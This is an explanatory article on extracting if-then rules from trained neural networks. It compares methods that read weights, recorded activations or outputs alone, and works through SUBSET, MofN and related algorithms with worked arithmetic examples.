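# Extracting rules from neural networks by reading their weights, compared with extracting them from inputs and outputs

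## What rule extraction is, and the two kinds of access to a network

Rule extraction restates what a trained neural network has learned as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this is the answer". A network stores what it has learned as numbers, and people usually cannot tell from these numbers which inputs matter or how they combine. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

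*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to a routine that Gallant published in 1988, which extracted rules from a simple network so that an expert system could explain its inferences. Many methods followed in the 1990s, then fewer, but interest has since revived. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) also covers other opaque models and analyses 132 extraction methods.

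One can extract rules from a neural network by reading its weights, or by giving it inputs and learning rules from its outputs. The choice affects how much computing the extraction takes and how far one can trust the rules on untested inputs.

### Units, weights and layers

A network consists of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. What it sends on, its activation, depends on how this weighted sum compares with the unit's threshold. With a step function the activation is 1 if

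w1a1 + w2a2 + ... + wnan > t

and 0 otherwise, where the a's are the incoming activations, the w's the weights and t the threshold. Many papers move the threshold to the other side and call it the bias: they add a number θ to the sum and ask whether the total exceeds 0. The two conventions agree if θ = −t.

Steps are hard to train because the usual training algorithm needs a slope to work out how to change each weight to lower the error, and a step does not have one. Most networks therefore use a smoother function. The logistic sigmoid turns a weighted sum s into 1/(1 + e^−(s−t)), which is close to 0 well below the threshold t, exactly one half at the threshold and close to 1 well above it. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, has activation 0 up to the threshold and s − t beyond it. A sigmoid unit can therefore be half on, and a ReLU unit's activation has no upper limit. Many early extraction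 methods ignored this and treated every sigmoid as a step, which can put errors into the rules even if the rest of the extraction is correct.

Units come in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case. A yes/no feature takes one unit with activation 0 or 1, and a feature with n possible values usually takes n units. These activations feed one or more hidden layers, and the last hidden layer feeds the output layer. Without hidden units, a classifier can only separate its classes with a flat boundary. Someone must also choose a convention for reading the output, such as "yes if the activation exceeds 0.5" or "the class whose unit has the highest activation". An extracted rule describes the network together with that convention.

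### The forms a rule can take

Craven works through a network so small that it has a single output unit, with a step function. Five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, feed it with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its threshold is 9. Three rules describe when it is on:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then on
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then on
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then on

Each is a conjunction: all its conditions must hold. Take the second. Inputs x1 and x2 contribute 10, the absence of x5 removes the only negative weight, and neither x3 nor x4 can pull the sum down, so the unit is on whatever their values. Drop "not x5" and the sum can fall to 6, which is below the threshold. (How to find all such combinations without trying every one is a search problem, and a hard one when a unit has many inputs.)

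An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Craven's three conjunctions can be written as one rule of this form: if x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}, then on. A rule that requires "at least 5 of these 10 conditions" replaces 252 separate conjunctions.

A decision tree arranges conditions in order. Craven's teaching example, on heart disease, starts with the resting electrocardiogram. Depending on the reading, the tree may then test whether cholesterol exceeds 200, and every path ends in "disease" or "okay". The conditions along a path are joined by "and", so a tree can be rewritten as a list of rules, one for each path from root to leaf.

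All of these test one input at a time. An oblique condition tests a weighted sum of several inputs, such as "x1 + x2 is greater than 1.5". A step unit is already an oblique condition. For example, Craven's unit is on exactly when 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 > 9. This rule only restates the unit's weights. Duch notes in *Understanding the data* that, on some data, trees with oblique conditions are smaller and give markedly better results, but their rules are less comprehensible.

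### Why people want the rules

The most common reason for extracting rules is to check how a network reaches its decisions. A doctor who will rely on a network wants to know how it arrives at a diagnosis, and Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, lists verification, traceability and hazard mitigation among the uses of extracted rules in safety-critical systems. Another reason is to make discoveries. The network may have learned a regularity in the data that no expert had noticed, and an expert can examine it when it is written as a rule.

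People also want to move a network's knowledge into a database query or another program. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1991) set a network's initial weights from rules that experts had written, trained it on data, and then extracted refined rules from it. On molecular biology problems, the refined rules were nearly as accurate as the network.

Rules can also be learned directly from data, without a network. Craven argues that extracting them from a network can still be worthwhile, because on some problems networks predict better than methods that learn rules directly. This argument justifies extraction only where the network has that advantage. It doesn't apply to someone who has to keep using an existing network and wants to know what it does.

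### The labels of 1995

Most writers still classify the methods using the taxonomy in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Its best-known dimension is "translucency", the degree to which a method looks inside the network. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by examining the units but producing rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

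Craven made much the same distinction a year later, using different terms. He called methods "local" if they break the network into single-layer pieces and "global" if they describe its outputs in terms of its inputs. The terms have since changed meaning, and a local explanation now concerns one particular input, while a global explanation concerns the network's behaviour as a whole.

The 1995 labels are still in use. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) and *Bern2Edge* (2026) both divide earlier work into pedagogical and decompositional methods. But experts disagree about how to classify some methods. Zhou classifies the RX method as decompositional, while Hailesilassie considers it eclectic. Both classify validity interval analysis, which Thrun published in 1995, as pedagogical, the black-box category. Yet as Craven describes it, the method works out the range of activations each unit can take, given the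 conditions of a candidate rule, and passes these ranges forwards and backwards through the network by linear programming, which requires the weights.

The labels don't distinguish between what the finished rules refer to and what the method had to read to find them. Thrun's method, for example, reads the whole network, including its weights, to find rules that refer only to inputs and outputs.

### Three levels of access

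When judging how far to trust a rule, it is more useful to ask what the method had to read, and there are three possible answers.

The fullest kind of access is to the network's weights and thresholds. Weight-based extraction derives rules from these values, which determine the network's response to every possible input, including inputs that appear in no data set.

Next come recorded activations. Here one runs a collection of inputs through the network, notes what each hidden unit does, and looks for rules in the notes. Many methods that carry the label "decompositional" work like this. A clear case is ECLAIRE, the algorithm that Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. It goes through the hidden layers one at a time:

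1. Run the training samples through the network, and record the layer's activations and the network's final answer for each sample.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from the activations, and turn the tree into rules.
3. For each of these rules, mark every sample according to whether the rule's "if" part holds for it, and train another tree to predict that mark from the original inputs.
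4. Replace the "if" part with the conditions on inputs that the new tree supplies.

No step uses the network's weights. DeepRED, an earlier method for deep networks, also describes hidden layers with decision trees, but works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. *NEUROLOGIC* nevertheless describes decompositional methods as using a network's "structure and learned weights", and cites the DeepRED line of work among its examples.

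The most limited kind of access is to the network's outputs alone. Query-based extraction feeds chosen inputs to the network and learns rules from the outputs, without needing to know how the network works inside. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes one such algorithm, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree.

| What the method reads | Example | Usual label |
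| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and thresholds | Validity interval analysis | Pedagogical |
| Activations recorded on data | ECLAIRE, DeepRED | Decompositional |
| Answers only | TREPAN | Pedagogical |

Recorded activations come from inside the network, but they are still a sample, so they belong nearer to the network's answers than to its weights. Suppose, for example, that x5 is false in every recorded case for Craven's unit. In those records the unit is on whenever x1 and x2 are true and whenever x1 and x3 are true, so a tree trained on them will learn those two rules. The weight of −4 on x5 shows that the rules are incomplete, because when x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, the sum is 6 and the unit is off.

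Some recent work still confuses the two kinds of access. *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, describes its pipeline as extracting logic "from subsymbolic weights" and lists an exact translation of the network among its contributions. But the extraction step trains a decision tree to imitate the network's answers. The paper later explains that the tree only approximates the network, and that only the conversion of the tree into rules is exact.

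### Fidelity, accuracy and the rest

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the right answer. In Zhou's notation, with fR for the rules, fN for the network, h for the truth and x drawn from a test set:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[fR(x) ≠ fN(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[fR(x) ≠ h(x)]

Rules can have perfect fidelity or perfect accuracy and still do no better than chance on the other measure. Suppose the right answer for Craven's unit were the value of x4, the one input to which the unit gives no weight. The unit would then be right on 16 of the 32 possible inputs. His three rules, with "otherwise off" added, copy the unit perfectly, so they would have 100% fidelity but only 50% accuracy. The rule "if x4 then on, otherwise off" would have 100% accuracy, but its fidelity would be only 50%, which makes it worthless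 as an account of the unit.

When a network makes an error, the rules extracted from it must either repeat the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity to the network. Zhou concludes that researchers had been using the term "rule extraction" for two different goals. One is to produce a good, readable predictor, whether or not it matches the network. The other is to understand the network, which requires fidelity rather than accuracy. Rules that do better than the network are even unwelcome for this second goal, because they cannot be describing how it works. This seems right, and it means that we learn little about the network from the rules' accuracy alone.

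In the breast-cancer case of Alsowail and colleagues, the network had an accuracy of 0.94 and the full set of 14 extracted rules had an accuracy of 0.89. The rules and the network must therefore have given different answers on at least about 5% of the test set, so fidelity was at most about 0.95. Dropping three rules raised the rules' accuracy to 0.92, but may not have made them a better description of the network. With two classes, accuracies of 0.94 and 0.92 are compatible with any fidelity from 0.86 to 0.98.

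Comprehensibility is harder to measure. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each, but this measures only length. Even a two-condition rule is unreadable if its conditions refer to hidden units that don't correspond to any named concept in the problem domain. Craven points out that this is often the case, because the network spreads each meaningful feature over many units.

Fidelity is a share, so it depends on which inputs one counts, unlike two stricter properties, soundness and completeness. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats a rule as a claim that whenever an input x satisfies some condition, the network's output N(x) satisfies another. A single exception makes the claim false. A rule set is sound if every rule holds for every input it covers, and complete if one can derive the network's answer to every input from the rules. (El Mekkaoui and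 colleagues use "completeness" for a weaker property, the share of examples that the rules cover, right or wrong.) Craven's three rules are sound, and with "otherwise off" they are also complete. Without the third rule, the remaining two are still sound but no longer complete.

A rule set that is both sound and complete has a fidelity of 100% on any sample, but a rule set can have 100% fidelity on one sample without being both sound and complete. For example, the two rules learned from records in which x5 was always false, again with "otherwise off", agree with the unit on all 16 inputs where x5 is false but on only 12 of the 16 where x5 is true.

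Methods can also have one property without the other. Gallant's later rule-testing procedure, as Craven describes it, passes ranges of activation through the network and accepts only rules that hold, but it can miss the most general rules and return needlessly narrow ones. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method ran the network twice for each candidate rule, once with only the rule's required inputs switched on and once with its forbidden inputs switched on as well. They accepted the rule if the answer changed from yes to no. Because they limited the number of "not" conditions, the method could accept a rule with two such conditions when the network needed three.

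## Reading one unit: finding the sets of weights that switch it on

If every input to a unit is 0 or 1, the unit computes a logical function, because each combination of inputs switches it either on or off. The oldest weight-based methods describe this function with conjunctions, which are sets of conditions that together switch the unit on whatever the values of its other inputs. The weights determine how much the other inputs can change the unit's weighted sum, so checking any such set takes only addition.

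### When a set of conditions is enough

Take a unit A with four yes/no inputs. B, C and D each have weight 2, E has weight −2 and the threshold is 3, so A is on when

2B + 2C + 2D − 2E > 3

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses a unit of this kind, in which B, C and D have the same weight and E has the negative of that weight.

B and C together contribute 4, which is above the threshold. But the rule "if B and C, then A" is false, because the sum can be as low as 2 when E is also true. A rule has to hold even when every input it doesn't mention takes the value that makes the sum smallest, which is 0 for an input with a positive weight and 1 for an input with a negative weight.

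It follows that no rule for switching A on needs the condition "not B" or the condition "E", since either one only lowers the sum. Positive weights give plain conditions and negative weights give negated ones. Let P be the set of inputs that a rule requires to be true and N the set that it requires to be false. The rule holds for every input exactly when

(sum of the weights in P) + (sum of all negative weights outside N) > threshold

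This is the sufficiency condition. For "B, C and not E" the left side is 4 + 0 = 4. For "B, C and D" it is 6 − 2 = 4. The condition yields four rules for A:

- if B and C and D, then A
- if B and C and not E, then A
- if B and D and not E, then A
- if C and D and not E, then A

Drop any one condition from any of them and the left side falls to 2, so none can be made more general.

One can also get rid of the negative weights before starting. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, do this by replacing an input with its negation. Since E equals 1 − (not E), the term −2E equals 2(not E) − 2, and moving the constant to the other side gives

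2B + 2C + 2D + 2(not E) > 5

In this form, a set of conditions switches the unit on if its weights add up to more than 5. The weights of any three of the four conditions add up to 6, which is enough, but those of any two add up to only 4.

The worst case assumes that the inputs can vary independently, but the inputs that encode a feature with several values can't. Towell and Shavlik trained a network to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The network reads 57 positions and has four input units for each, one per nucleotide, of which exactly one is on. Suppose that the weights from one position's four units to a hidden unit are 0, −1, −2 and −3. If a rule doesn't specify the nucleotide at this position, the sufficiency condition subtracts 6, although the position can lower the sum by at most 3. Rules found this way still hold, but some include unnecessary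 conditions. Counting only the lowest of the four weights fixes this.

### Justifying a single conclusion

The first use of this arithmetic was to explain individual answers. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes an expert system called MACIE. The paper appeared a year before the article to which Zhou traces the field. MACIE's knowledge base is a network stored as a matrix of integer weights. It contains no rules, but MACIE justifies its conclusions with if-then rules.

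Gallant codes a true input as +1 and a false one as −1, and an unknown input adds nothing to the sum. In his small example three conclusions compete, and the one with the highest sum wins. The user has said that V2 is true, while V1 and V3 are unknown:

| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Sum so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
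| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 is 7 ahead of G2. The two unknown inputs can change this gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so MACIE can already conclude that G2 is false. G3 is only 3 ahead of G1, and the unknown inputs could change that gap by 1 + 9 = 10, so MACIE prompts for V3. It concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if V3 is false, whatever the value of V1.

These steps give the rules "if V2, then not G2", "if V2 and V3, then G1" and "if V2 and not V3, then G3". All three hold for every value of V1. The rule for G1 does not need the V2 condition, because when V3 is true, G1 wins even if V2 is false. It leads G3 by at least 5 and G2 by at least 8.

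Finding a short justification for one answer of one unit is easy. An algorithm can take the known inputs that favour the answer, largest weight first, and stop as soon as all the remaining inputs together could not reverse it. This needs one sort and one pass through the weights, even if the unit has hundreds of inputs. Describing the whole unit requires all of its rules, and finding them takes much more computation.

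### Searching through all the conjunctions

Each of a unit's n inputs can be plain, negated, or absent in a conjunction, so there are 3^n possible conjunctions. Craven explains that the signs of the weights cut this number to 2^n, because only one of the two forms of each input can help switch the unit on. The number falls from 81 to 16 for A, and from about 3.5 billion to about a million for a unit with 20 inputs.

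The simplest search starts with single conditions and moves up one size at a time. In the rewritten form of A, a single condition contributes 2 and a pair contributes 4, so all ten of these candidates fail. All four sets of three pass. The full set of four also passes, but it is redundant because each three-condition rule already covers that case. Towell and Shavlik likewise report finding five rules for their unit and keeping four.

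Sorting the conditions by weight saves some of this work. If the heaviest condition is not enough by itself, no other single condition is, and if the two heaviest are not enough together, no other pair is. For A, this replaces ten tests with two. Craven cites a 1994 analysis by Sethi and Yoo that found that the number of candidates a search may have to visit still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

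The early methods therefore searched only part of the space. Saito and Nakano (1988) separately limited the number of plain conditions and the number of negated conditions in a rule. They also considered only combinations of conditions that occurred together in the training data. If no training example had both B and C true, their search would skip "B and C and D" and "B and C and not E", and so miss half of A's rules. The missing rules would be those for inputs unlike the training data, where someone checking a network most needs them.

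The limit on negated conditions also let false rules pass the two-run test. Suppose A has a fifth input, F, also with weight −2, and each rule can have at most one negated condition. The candidate "B and C and not E" passes because the sum is 4 with only B and C on, and 2 when E is on too. But the rule is false, because the sum can also be 2 when its conditions hold and F is true. The sufficiency condition would have rejected the rule because it subtracts 2 for F, whose value the rule doesn't specify.

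A limit on rule length is hard to choose in advance. For one of their two biological problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that even the lowest safe limit could mean considering more than 100,000 sets of conditions. When a unit has many inputs, raising the limit by one condition adds many more sets. A unit with links to all 228 inputs of the promoter network has 25,878 pairs of inputs, about 1.9 million sets of three and about 110 million sets of four.

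Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced the KT algorithm and tried it on the detection of wind shear by infrared sensors. KT also limits the length of rules, according to Craven, but it looks for "disconfirming" rules as well as "confirming" ones. A disconfirming rule gives conditions that keep a unit off. The test is the mirror image of the sufficiency condition: the highest sum that the open inputs allow must not exceed the threshold. A has six such rules:

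- if not B and not C, then not A
- if not B and not D, then not A
- if not C and not D, then not A
- if E and not B, then not A
- if E and not C, then not A
- if E and not D, then not A

Having both kinds of rule helps when the search is incomplete. With confirming rules alone, one has to add "otherwise off", which gives the wrong answer for any input covered only by a rule that the search missed. If both kinds are available, an input that no rule covers is visibly undecided.

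### SUBSET: positive weights first, then negative

Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of this search, SUBSET, as a "straw man" against which to compare a new method, although they considered subset algorithms the best in print at the time. SUBSET deals with positive and negative weights in turn:

1. Among the inputs with positive weights, find subsets whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
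2. For each such subset, work out by how much it exceeds the threshold. Among the inputs with negative weights, find the smallest subsets that outweigh this excess. Each of them is enough to keep the unit off.
3. Write a rule that switches the unit on if the whole positive subset is true and none of the blocking subsets is entirely true.

For A this gives:

| Positive subset | Sum | Excess over 3 | Blocking subset | Conditions for A |
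| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, C | 4 | 1 | E | B and C and not E |
| B, D | 4 | 1 | E | B and D and not E |
| C, D | 4 | 1 | E | C and D and not E |
| B, C, D | 6 | 3 | none | B and C and D |

The search in step 1 cannot stop at the smallest subsets. The subset {B, C, D} contains {B, C}, but it produces its own rule because it exceeds the threshold by too much for E to block it.

If there are several blocking subsets, SUBSET introduces a helper condition, Z, meaning "something blocks this". With F added to the unit, either E or F can block {B, C}, so SUBSET writes "if E, then Z", "if F, then Z" and "if B and C and not Z, then A". Blocking {B, C, D} takes both E and F, so the helper rule for that set is "if E and F, then Z", with a new Z. Without the helper, {B, C, D} would need two conjunctions, one with "not E" and one with "not F".

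Both searches use branch and bound, which builds a subset one input at a time and abandons it once the remaining inputs could not bring its sum high enough. For example, once the search has left out B and C, it can only add D, which has a weight of 2, so it drops that branch. Branch and bound doesn't miss any qualifying subsets by itself, but SUBSET can miss some because it caps the number of positive subsets for each unit and the number of blocking subsets for each positive subset. Towell and Shavlik set these caps so that SUBSET returned about 300 rules in each of their two problems, and found that the rules were significantly less accurate than the networks.

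If a cap stops the search before it has found every positive subset, the rules miss some cases in which the unit is on, and if a cap stops it before it has found every blocking subset, the rules switch the unit on when it should be off. In the unit with F, a cap of one blocking subset might leave only "if E, then Z" for {B, C}, which would be the same false rule that Saito and Nakano's test accepts.

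Towell and Shavlik maintain that the only way to limit the kinds of error extracted rules make is to copy a unit and all its links. This seems too strong for a single unit, because a search that accepts a conjunction only if it meets the sufficiency condition can miss rules but can't add false ones. Their claim is more convincing for a whole network. If the rules for a hidden unit miss a case, and a rule in the next layer requires that unit to be off, the omission produces a false answer.

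### Small weights

According to Towell and Shavlik, most of the errors come from inputs with small weights, which appear in no rule but have a noticeable effect together. Including them can require many more rules. For example, the original A has four inputs. If it had ten more, each with a weight of −0.15, they would lower the sum by at most 1.5 in total. But "B and C and not E" exceeds the threshold by only 1, so the rule would fail when seven or more of the ten were true (7 × 0.15 = 1.05). To be certain, it would also have to require that four of the ten are false, and there are 210 ways to choose those four.

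Treating the other three rules the same way brings the total to 840. One more rule, with the conditions "B and C and D and not E", is correct whatever the values of the ten small inputs. The exact description of A has grown from 4 rules to 841. The original four rules are wrong only when exactly three of B, C, D and "not E" hold and at least seven of the small inputs are true. That happens for 704 of the 16,384 possible inputs, so the four short rules still have a fidelity of 95.7% if every input is counted once.

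Most people would choose the four rules over the 841, but the four are no longer sound. Their errors will be far more common if the ten small inputs are usually true in practice.

### How many rules a unit can need

A better search can't help if the list of rules is too long. Consider a unit with 15 inputs of equal weight that is on when a majority of them, at least 8, are true. Every set of 8 inputs gives a rule, and no smaller set does, so there are 6,435 rules. All of them are needed, because when exactly 8 inputs are true, only the rule that names those 8 applies. Adding two inputs makes the list nearly four times as long, and with 21 inputs there are 352,716 rules, each with 11 conditions.

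This function is simple enough to state in one line as an M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of these 21". A decision diagram can also represent it compactly because it stores shared sub-cases only once. A list of conjunctions is much longer because it needs a separate conjunction for each combination of 11.

The number of rules depends on how the weights are distributed. If a few weights are so large that they decide the outcome, a few short conjunctions describe the unit. The unit needs the most rules when many inputs have similar weights and none is decisive.

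### Tsukimoto's polynomial-time method

In 2000 Tsukimoto published a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. It approximates each unit with a Boolean function, whose only values are 0 and 1, and writes this function as conjunctions joined by "or". It then combines these expressions across units.

If A is a sigmoid unit, its activation might be 0.73 when only B and C are true, 0.95 when D is also true, and 0.27 when B, C and E are true. The nearest Boolean function rounds these values to 1, 1 and 0. Because a sigmoid's output crosses 0.5 at its threshold, rounding turns the unit into a step unit with the same weights, and the sufficiency condition applies unchanged.

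Rounding does no harm if A is the output unit and the cutoff for its answer is one half. But if A feeds another unit through a weight of 4, its true contributions in the three cases are about 2.9, 3.8 and 1.1, while the rounded contributions are 4, 4 and 0. Errors this large can change the next unit's output. Methods that make the same assumption often try to reduce the error during training. Fu, for example, used steep sigmoids, as Craven notes. If A's sigmoid were five times as steep, the activation of 0.73 would become 0.99.

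But rounding doesn't shorten the list of conjunctions. Liu and colleagues explain that Tsukimoto's method runs in polynomial time only if the user sets a fixed maximum number of conditions per conjunction. For a unit with 21 inputs, a maximum of three conditions leaves 1,562 candidates, counting the empty one, compared with about 2.1 million without a limit. Each further condition allowed raises the exponent of the polynomial, so the work grows faster with the number of inputs.

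Liu and colleagues warn that if the maximum number of conditions per conjunction is too low, the method may fail to extract a function at all. For example, a majority vote over 21 inputs needs at least eleven conditions to guarantee that the unit switches on, so with a maximum of ten, all 1,048,576 candidates fail. With no rules, the unit is described as always off, which is wrong for exactly half of the possible inputs. The method is more successful with units that have a few dominant weights. Any conjunction that passes the sufficiency condition is true of the rounded unit, whatever the maximum, so a low maximum can make the set of rules incomplete but not unsound.

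### Exact shortcuts for some units

Liu and colleagues developed an exact alternative for units with a convenient structure. After removing the negative weights, their first algorithm starts with x1, the input with the largest weight. If this weight reaches the threshold by itself, the rule begins "x1 or ...". If all the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the unit cannot be on without x1, so the rule begins "x1 and ...", and the algorithm subtracts the weight of x1 from the threshold. It then repeats the tests on the next input. If neither test succeeds, it stops without producing a complete rule.

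One of their examples is the unit

0.5x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.1x3 + 0.1x4 + 0.1x5 + 0.1x6 ≥ 1

Here a unit counts as on when its sum equals the threshold. Without x1, the other inputs add up to only 0.8, which is below the threshold, so x1 is necessary. Subtracting its weight leaves a threshold of 0.5. Without x2, the remaining inputs add up to only 0.4, so x2 is also necessary, and subtracting its weight leaves 0.1. Any one of the last four inputs is enough to reach that, so the rule is "x1 and x2 and at least one of x3 to x6". Tsukimoto's method gives four separate conjunctions for the same unit.

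The algorithm fails immediately on A because no condition is enough alone and none is necessary. A second algorithm then checks whether there is a number N such that any N conditions are always enough and N − 1 never are. It correctly returns "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". For a majority-type unit with five unequal weights, the second algorithm returned one rule, while Tsukimoto's method listed ten conjunctions.

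When both algorithms fail, Liu and colleagues split the unit into two smaller problems, one with the heaviest input true and one with it false, and try again on each. The result is exact, but in the worst case the time and the length of the formula still grow exponentially, and they acknowledged in 2020 that the approach needed further work to be practical for large networks. The method can also miss a simple rule because of one unimportant input. Their example is a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 that is on when the sum is at least 29. This unit is on exactly when at least three of the first six inputs are true, and the last input never makes a difference. The algorithm checks all seven inputs at once, so it did not find the rule "3 of these 6" and returned a formula several lines long.

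## Grouping similar weights into M-of-N rules

When several inputs have the same weight, one M-of-N rule can replace many conjunctions, as "3 of {B, C, D, not E}" does for unit A. Towell and Shavlik often saw such patterns in the rules that SUBSET found, and their MofN algorithm (1993) looks for them directly. It groups links of similar weight and treats the links in a group as interchangeable, so only the number of true inputs in each group matters. The majority unit with 21 inputs then has 22 possible counts, from 0 to 21, instead of about two million combinations of inputs.

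M-of-N rules can express any conjunction, such as "3 of 3", and can also express "or", as in "1 of 3". But they count every condition equally, and training rarely makes two weights exactly equal. MofN therefore has to set similar weights equal, which changes the network that the rules are supposed to describe.

### The six steps

MofN treats the hidden and output units as follows:

1. Cluster the weights. Each link into a unit starts as a cluster of its own. The algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until no two are closer than 0.25. According to Craven, it compares the sizes of the weights and ignores their signs, which would let "not E" join B, C and D.
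2. Average each cluster. Every link takes on the average weight of its cluster.
3. Drop clusters that cannot matter. One test is arithmetical: a cluster goes if no setting of its inputs could change whether the unit's sum exceeds the threshold. The other test uses the training examples. It sets a cluster's contribution to zero on each example, and the cluster goes if this never switches the unit on or off.
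4. Retrain the thresholds. The weights stay fixed while the usual training algorithm adjusts the thresholds, with sigmoids at least five times as steep as before.
5. Write the rule. Each unit becomes one rule, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Simplify the rule. Where possible, plain M-of-N conditions replace the weights and the threshold.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate this with a unit that has seven inputs. Three heavy links have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and four light ones have weights of 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0. Clustering and averaging turn these into three links of 6.1 and four of 1.1. The sum then depends only on how many inputs of each kind are on:

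| Heavy inputs on | Sum with no light inputs | Sum with all four light inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

One heavy input can bring the sum to 10.5 at most, and two bring it to at least 12.2. If the threshold is at least 10.5 but less than 12.2, one heavy input is never enough and two always are, whatever the values of the light inputs. Towell and Shavlik used the same example in 1991, and their drawing shows a threshold of 10.9. With that threshold, the arithmetical test drops the light cluster, and the rule becomes "2 of 3" heavy inputs.

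The rule is also correct for the unit's original weights, before averaging, if the unit is treated as a step unit, as two sums show. The largest heavy weight plus all the light ones is 10.6, which is below the threshold, and the two smallest heavy weights add up to 12.0, which is above it.

With a threshold of 12.1, averaging would have caused an error. The two inputs with weights of 6.0 add up to 12.0, so the original unit would stay off when only those two are on. After averaging, any two heavy inputs add up to 12.2 and switch the unit on. Retraining the threshold cannot fix this, because all three pairs now have the same sum.

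The test on training examples can instead drop a cluster that matters. Suppose the threshold is 10.0. One heavy input and all four light ones then switch the unit on, so the light cluster passes the arithmetical test. But it changes the result for only 3 of the 128 possible input combinations. If the training set contains none of these three, the training-example test drops the cluster, and the rule "2 of 3" is wrong for all of them.

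The thresholds need retraining because averaging weights and dropping clusters have changed the units' sums, and because the rules round every activation to 0 or 1.

Simplification can turn one weighted rule into several. In an example from Towell and Shavlik, a unit is on when

5.1 × (number true of p, q, r, s) + 3.5 × (number true of x, y, z) > 10

This is the same as three rules:

- if at least 2 of {p, q, r, s}, then on
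- if at least 1 of {p, q, r, s} and at least 2 of {x, y, z}, then on
- if x and y and z, then on

Written as conjunctions, they would take 19 rules. If the simplified version would need more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted one.

Towell and Shavlik estimate that the method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. They cannot give an exact figure because one step is a round of training. This training is fairly quick because only the thresholds change and the network usually has less than a tenth of its original links by then.

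### KBANN and the need for prior rules

The algorithm works best if the weights already form loose clusters. Towell and Shavlik got such weights from KBANN, a program that turns rules written by experts into a network. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each of its conditions becomes a link with a large weight, about 4, or −4 if the condition is negated, according to Craven. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, extra units represent the alternatives. KBANN also adds links with weights near 0, so that training can use features the experts left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

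One of the experts' promoter rules requires the letters TATAAT at a fixed place in the DNA sequence. If each letter's link has a weight of 4, six matches total 24 and five total 20, so a threshold of 22 requires all six. If training lowers the threshold to 18, five matches are enough and the rule becomes "5 of 6". Towell and Shavlik found this kind of loosening in their trained promoter network. Many of the extracted rules accept a partial match, although the experts' rules require a match at every position they name.

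KBANN also names the hidden units. A unit built from the rules for "minus35", one of the two regions where a protein binds to the promoter, keeps that name in the extracted rules. The name remains accurate only if training does not change what the unit responds to. Towell and Shavlik report that meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work by Sutton suggesting that this may not be true in general. They also explain that if the experts' rules lack a concept that the problem requires, training alters an existing unit to represent it, which makes the unit's old name misleading.

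### Testing the rules on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik ran MofN on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognize promoters among 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence when it makes a protein. Each example had to be classified as one of two kinds of junction or as neither, and the data were 1,000 sequences drawn at random from a set of 3,190. The experts' rules alone were right for 50% of the promoter data and 61% of the splice-junction data, largely because their output was nearly always "no".

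For each problem, they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. In each run, they split the sequences into ten parts and trained ten networks, testing each on a different part after training it on the other nine.

On the promoter problem, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on the test sequences than SUBSET's. They also beat C4.5, LINUS and EITHER, three programs that produce rules without using a network. The difference in accuracy between the rules and the networks was not statistically significant. On the splice junctions, MofN did about as well as the networks, C4.5 and LINUS, while SUBSET did much worse. (EITHER cannot handle rules with negation, so it has no result there.)

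Towell and Shavlik admit that DNA problems may suit their method unusually well. A promoter may work when enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is an M-of-N condition, and the rival programs cannot easily express such conditions.

SUBSET produced much larger rule sets than MofN. It extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. Before simplification, MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the experts' and about as many conditions.

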